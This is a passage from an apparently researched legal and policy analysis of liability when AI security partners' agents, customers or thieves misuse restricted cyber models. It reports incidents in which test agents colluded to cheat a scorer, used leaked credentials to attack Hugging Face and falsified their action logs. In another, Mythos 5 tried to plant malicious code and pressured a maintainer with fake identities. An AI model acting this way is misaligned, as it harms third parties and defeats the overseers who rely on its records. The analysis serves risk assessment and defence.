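This duty falls on the maker of the flawed product, so a partner that finds a flaw in a customer's software doesn't have to report it under these rules. A vendor would have to report an attack that exploits a flaw in its own security product. The Act defines active exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor", and it is unclear whether that includes an agent that enters a third party's system by mistake.

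The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies building on it documentation that lets them understand its abilities and limits. For the most capable models, the developer must also run adversarial tests, protect the model from attack and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But the Act doesn't require the developer to publish how often a model leaves its authorised scope, which is probably what a penetration testing firm most needs to know. It also gives victims no right to damages, and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

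### A customer lies about owning the target

Suppose a customer hires a partner to test an online shop and provides a forged letter from the owner. The partner's consultants use a restricted model to break in, and the shop loses a day's sales.

The partner was in the best position to prevent this. It could have asked the customer to put a particular file on the shop's server, which would have been difficult for someone who didn't control the site. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* advises security providers to define each customer's scope before they add Daybreak to a managed service. Defining the scope would help only if the provider also checked that the systems in it belonged to the customer. The developer can require such checks but is poorly placed to carry them out.

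The shop would probably notice the attack first, because the partner and the developer would see what looked like an ordinary authorised test. The shop could sue the customer, and could sue the partner for negligence. The consultants' honest belief that they had permission would help them against a criminal charge, but a civil court could still ask whether a competent tester would have checked the letter.

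If the shop also sued OpenAI, the partner would probably have to pay OpenAI's costs under the August addendum, which forbids unauthorised access and has no exception for a partner that acted in good faith. The partner could then try to recover the money from the customer who lied. If that customer had disappeared or had no money, the partner or its insurer would probably bear the loss.

A customer could also upload stolen code to a tool that returns patches. Hacking laws would apply more easily to the theft than to the scan, which may not involve breaking into a computer. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the partner guarantees that it has the right to submit its inputs, including material its users upload, and indemnifies Anthropic against claims over them. The partner could therefore have to pay even if it didn't know the code was stolen, so ownership checks protect the partner as well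 as the code's owner.

### A thief uses a partner's credentials

Someone who steals a consultant's login could use the partner's account to plan an attack on a water company. The partner could make this harder with hardware security keys and a short list of approved users. The developer could require both. It could also accept connections only from approved addresses, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber.

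The developer might notice a login from a new place or an unusual burst of requests. The partner can compare the account's activity with the work its consultants were doing, if it keeps the records. Neither check is certain to work. The group that used Mythos Preview without approval in April had access for two weeks before journalists reported it.

The water company would probably have trouble finding the thief, so it might sue the partner for poor security. Courts are often reluctant to make one company pay for a stranger's crime against another. The water company would have to show that the partner owed it a duty of care and could have foreseen the attack. Foreseeability would be easier to show than usual, because the partner knew the developer had restricted the model over concerns about what criminals could do with it.

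The partner could owe far more under OpenAI's contract than under Anthropic's. OpenAI's addendum covers "any use" of the approved credentials that breaks its rules, so the partner would have to indemnify OpenAI without a cap for the thief's attack. Anthropic's commercial terms cover misuse by the partner or its users, and a thief is arguably neither. Anthropic could still claim that the partner had failed in its responsibility for the account, but the twelve-month cap would probably apply to that claim. Anthropic may have closed this gap in its unpublished partner agreement.

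The partner would probably bear most of the cost, including claims from any clients whose reports the thief had read. The water company would bear any losses it couldn't recover. The partner's other customers could be affected too, since the developer might suspend the account while it investigated.

### An agent leaves its authorised scope

An agent can also cause damage when everyone involved is honest. Suppose a hospital agrees to a test of its own network, and the partner's agent finds a password for a supplier's server and uses it. Two incidents in July 2026 suggest this could happen, although neither involved a partner's product.

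#### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing whether its agents could turn known flaws into working exploits. The agents were meant to work separately, but many found a way to communicate through a system that supplied them with software. They then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the attack developed.

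OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, where many looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents hoped to find other runs of the test on the platform and learn how the scorer worked. The next day, they uploaded malicious datasets and ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

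About 700 agents joined the attack because they expected it to help the group's research, although they recognised that it was out of scope and unethical. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which partners can use through Daybreak Blue, and an internal model that Wijk and colleagues describe as highly persistent. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. A partner would normally run far fewer agents and give them a real customer's scope, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a commercial test would go wrong.

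But it does show that an agent's own records can be unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents falsified some of the recorded actions. They did this on a small scale and said they were trying to fool the scorer. If an agent can change the record of its commands, its partner can't rely on that record to prove that the agent stayed in scope. The partner would need a separate log, such as one kept by the network equipment that carries the agent's traffic.

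#### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The behaviour began on July 25, and the institute's security team noticed it on July 28 because data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but it had no system for watching the tests as they ran.

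The figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are poor estimates of the risk in commercial work. The runs weren't independent, because some agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. A faulty prompt also led some agents to conclude that there was no permitted way to succeed.

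Some of the conditions could still occur in a partner's work. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and a partner testing a live system may do both. The partner's agent may also face the kind of impossible task that seems to have encouraged both incidents, because a well-defended network may have no way in that stays within the agreed scope.

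The institute hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or attacking outside systems. A clear instruction might have helped, but it is hard to say how much because the cause of the behaviour isn't fully clear. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack. Anthropic searched the model's training for the source of what it calls biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause, though it found that such reasoning had decreased across its models over time. Until developers understand the cause better, a partner would be safer blocking the agent's connections to unapproved systems than relying on instructions alone.

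#### Who would answer to the supplier

In the hospital's case, the partner could have prevented the damage by limiting which systems the agent could reach. The developer could have trained the model to stay within scope more reliably. The hospital could have helped by giving the partner an accurate list of connected systems. If the partner monitored the agent's traffic from outside, it could detect the problem. Otherwise, the supplier might be the first to notice.

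The supplier never signed the hospital's contract with the partner, so the liability cap in that contract wouldn't limit the supplier's claim. It would probably sue the partner for negligence first. It could also sue the hospital for giving poor instructions, or the developer for supplying an unsafe model. A claim against the developer would be expensive to prove, because the supplier would need evidence about the model's training and earlier failures.

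The July incidents would make such evidence easier to find. A developer that has published accounts of agents attacking strangers will have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen another case. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe in Mythos 5. It has since added tests, including one that cannot be solved within the permitted scope. A partner that read these reports and still ran an agent without network limits would also be in a weak position.

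OpenAI could try to pass its costs to the partner. Its Cyber Abuse Policy forbids dual-use activity "in excess of granted authorization", but the August addendum doesn't address whether it matters that the model exceeded its authorization without a person deciding to. For some agent features, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) explicitly make the user responsible for the agents' actions and for suitable oversight. That clause may not cover a partner's own agent built on a cyber model. Unless the partner could prove that OpenAI was at fault, the partner would most likely bear the loss.

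### California and the FTC

State officials responded to the Hugging Face break-in within weeks. A group of 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all related materials, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Later in August, Alabama issued a subpoena, which its attorney general announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

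On November 16, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

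OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and a spokesperson pointed to its published investigations and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs having the same problem may affect what counts as reasonable care, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own record.

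California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules, which cover interference with rights that many people share. It wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The maximum penalty per defendant would be $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. The court order could matter more to partners than the penalty because it might change how OpenAI tests and monitors the models they use.

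The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the commission was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The commission has not accused either company of breaking the law.

Both cases rest partly on laws against misleading the public. Neither concerns a partner's product, but those laws apply to security vendors too. If a vendor advertises human oversight and then lets its agent attack live systems unattended, a regulator could act without proving that the agent damaged anything.

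### Developer, partner or both

One argument for holding the developer responsible is that it controls the model. A partner can't retrain Mythos 5 or see every failure that Anthropic finds in testing, while one improvement by Anthropic could protect every partner's customers. The developer also chooses its partners and usually has more money than they do to compensate victims.

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, an online essay, compares developers that verify their users with banks, which must check who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. The comparison supports a duty to vet and monitor users, but it gives less support for making developers compensate victims. US regulators can fine a bank that fails to make these checks, but the main law requiring them doesn't let a criminal's victims sue the bank.

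Developers can reply that they don't know which systems a customer has agreed to have tested. If they had to pay for every mistake in the field, they might admit only large, financially strong vendors, making it even harder for small firms to join. Developers would also have more reason to inspect customers' confidential data.

The partner agrees the scope, hires the staff and earns the fee, so it makes sense for the partner to answer for forged permissions and stolen passwords. But if only the partner is liable, it may not be able to pay. An uncapped indemnity from a consultancy with $3 million in assets won't cover a $30 million loss. The developer also has less reason to fix problems in the model if it expects its partners to pay for them.

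A formula from US negligence law helps to compare the precautions available to each side. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is careless when its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose each engagement has a 1% chance that the agent leaves its scope, at an average cost of $5 million. The expected harm is $50,000, so a network filter that costs $20,000 and prevents nearly all of it is worth buying. Suppose the developer could also halve the risk across 1,000 engagements by spending $10 million on training. That would prevent $25 million of expected harm if partners had no filters. The training would still leave $25,000 of expected harm per engagement, so the filter would be worth buying if it prevented more than 80% of that. If only one side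 were liable, the other would have little financial reason to pay for its own precaution.

These figures are invented, but they support shared responsibility for agents that leave their scope. The drawback is that the companies may spend years arguing over whether the model or the partner's settings caused the damage. The EU directive partly addresses this for individual victims, who can claim the full amount from any liable company and leave the companies to divide it. A business victim in the United States may not have that option, since the rules vary by state. Reliable logs would make the division easier, which is a reason to require them in the contracts. The argument for making the partner pay is stronger when a permission is forged or a password is stolen, provided the developer followed its own vetting and monitoring rules.

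### What insurance can cover

Insurance can help when a partner can't pay. It can also make the partner more careful, if insurers require measures such as hardware keys and separate logs before they offer cover.

CrowdStrike brought insurers into Project QuiltWorks, a group of companies that uses Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to help customers find and fix flaws. According to MSSP Alert's *MSSPs see new opportunity as CrowdStrike extends QuiltWorks to cyber insurance*, the new members included the insurers Coalition, Liberty Mutual and Resilience and the brokers Lockton and Marsh. CrowdStrike's Daniel Bernard said insurers can't take on risk from frontier AI "blindly" and need confidence that customers have the right protections.

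The arrangement is meant to give insurers data on a customer's weaknesses and how quickly it fixes them, which should help insurers set prices. But it mainly concerns customers attacked by criminals who use AI. MSSP Alert doesn't describe a policy for a partner whose own agent attacks a third party. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in persuading insurers that its products reduce risk, so insurers would need to compare its customers' insurance claims with those of similar companies that use other products.

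A partner would more likely turn to professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in work for clients. But many liability policies exclude obligations that a company has only because it agreed to them in a contract, and these could include an uncapped indemnity to a developer. A partner could therefore be insured against a client's lawsuit but not against OpenAI's demand for repayment. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, also introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026.

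The customer's own insurer may pay first. If an agent crashes a hospital's network, the hospital could claim on its cyber policy, and the insurer could then pursue the partner for the money. The partner's contract with the hospital may limit how much the insurer can recover.

Many partners depend on the same few models, so their claims, like leaks, could come all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 200 partners, each with a 1% chance of a claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will receive five or fewer in about 98% of years. If they all depend on one fault in a shared model, it will receive none in 99% of years and 200 in the other 1%. Both cases average two claims a year, but the second requires the insurer to hold far more money in reserve to cover 200 claims at once. It will either charge partners for that or limit how much it pays for a single fault.
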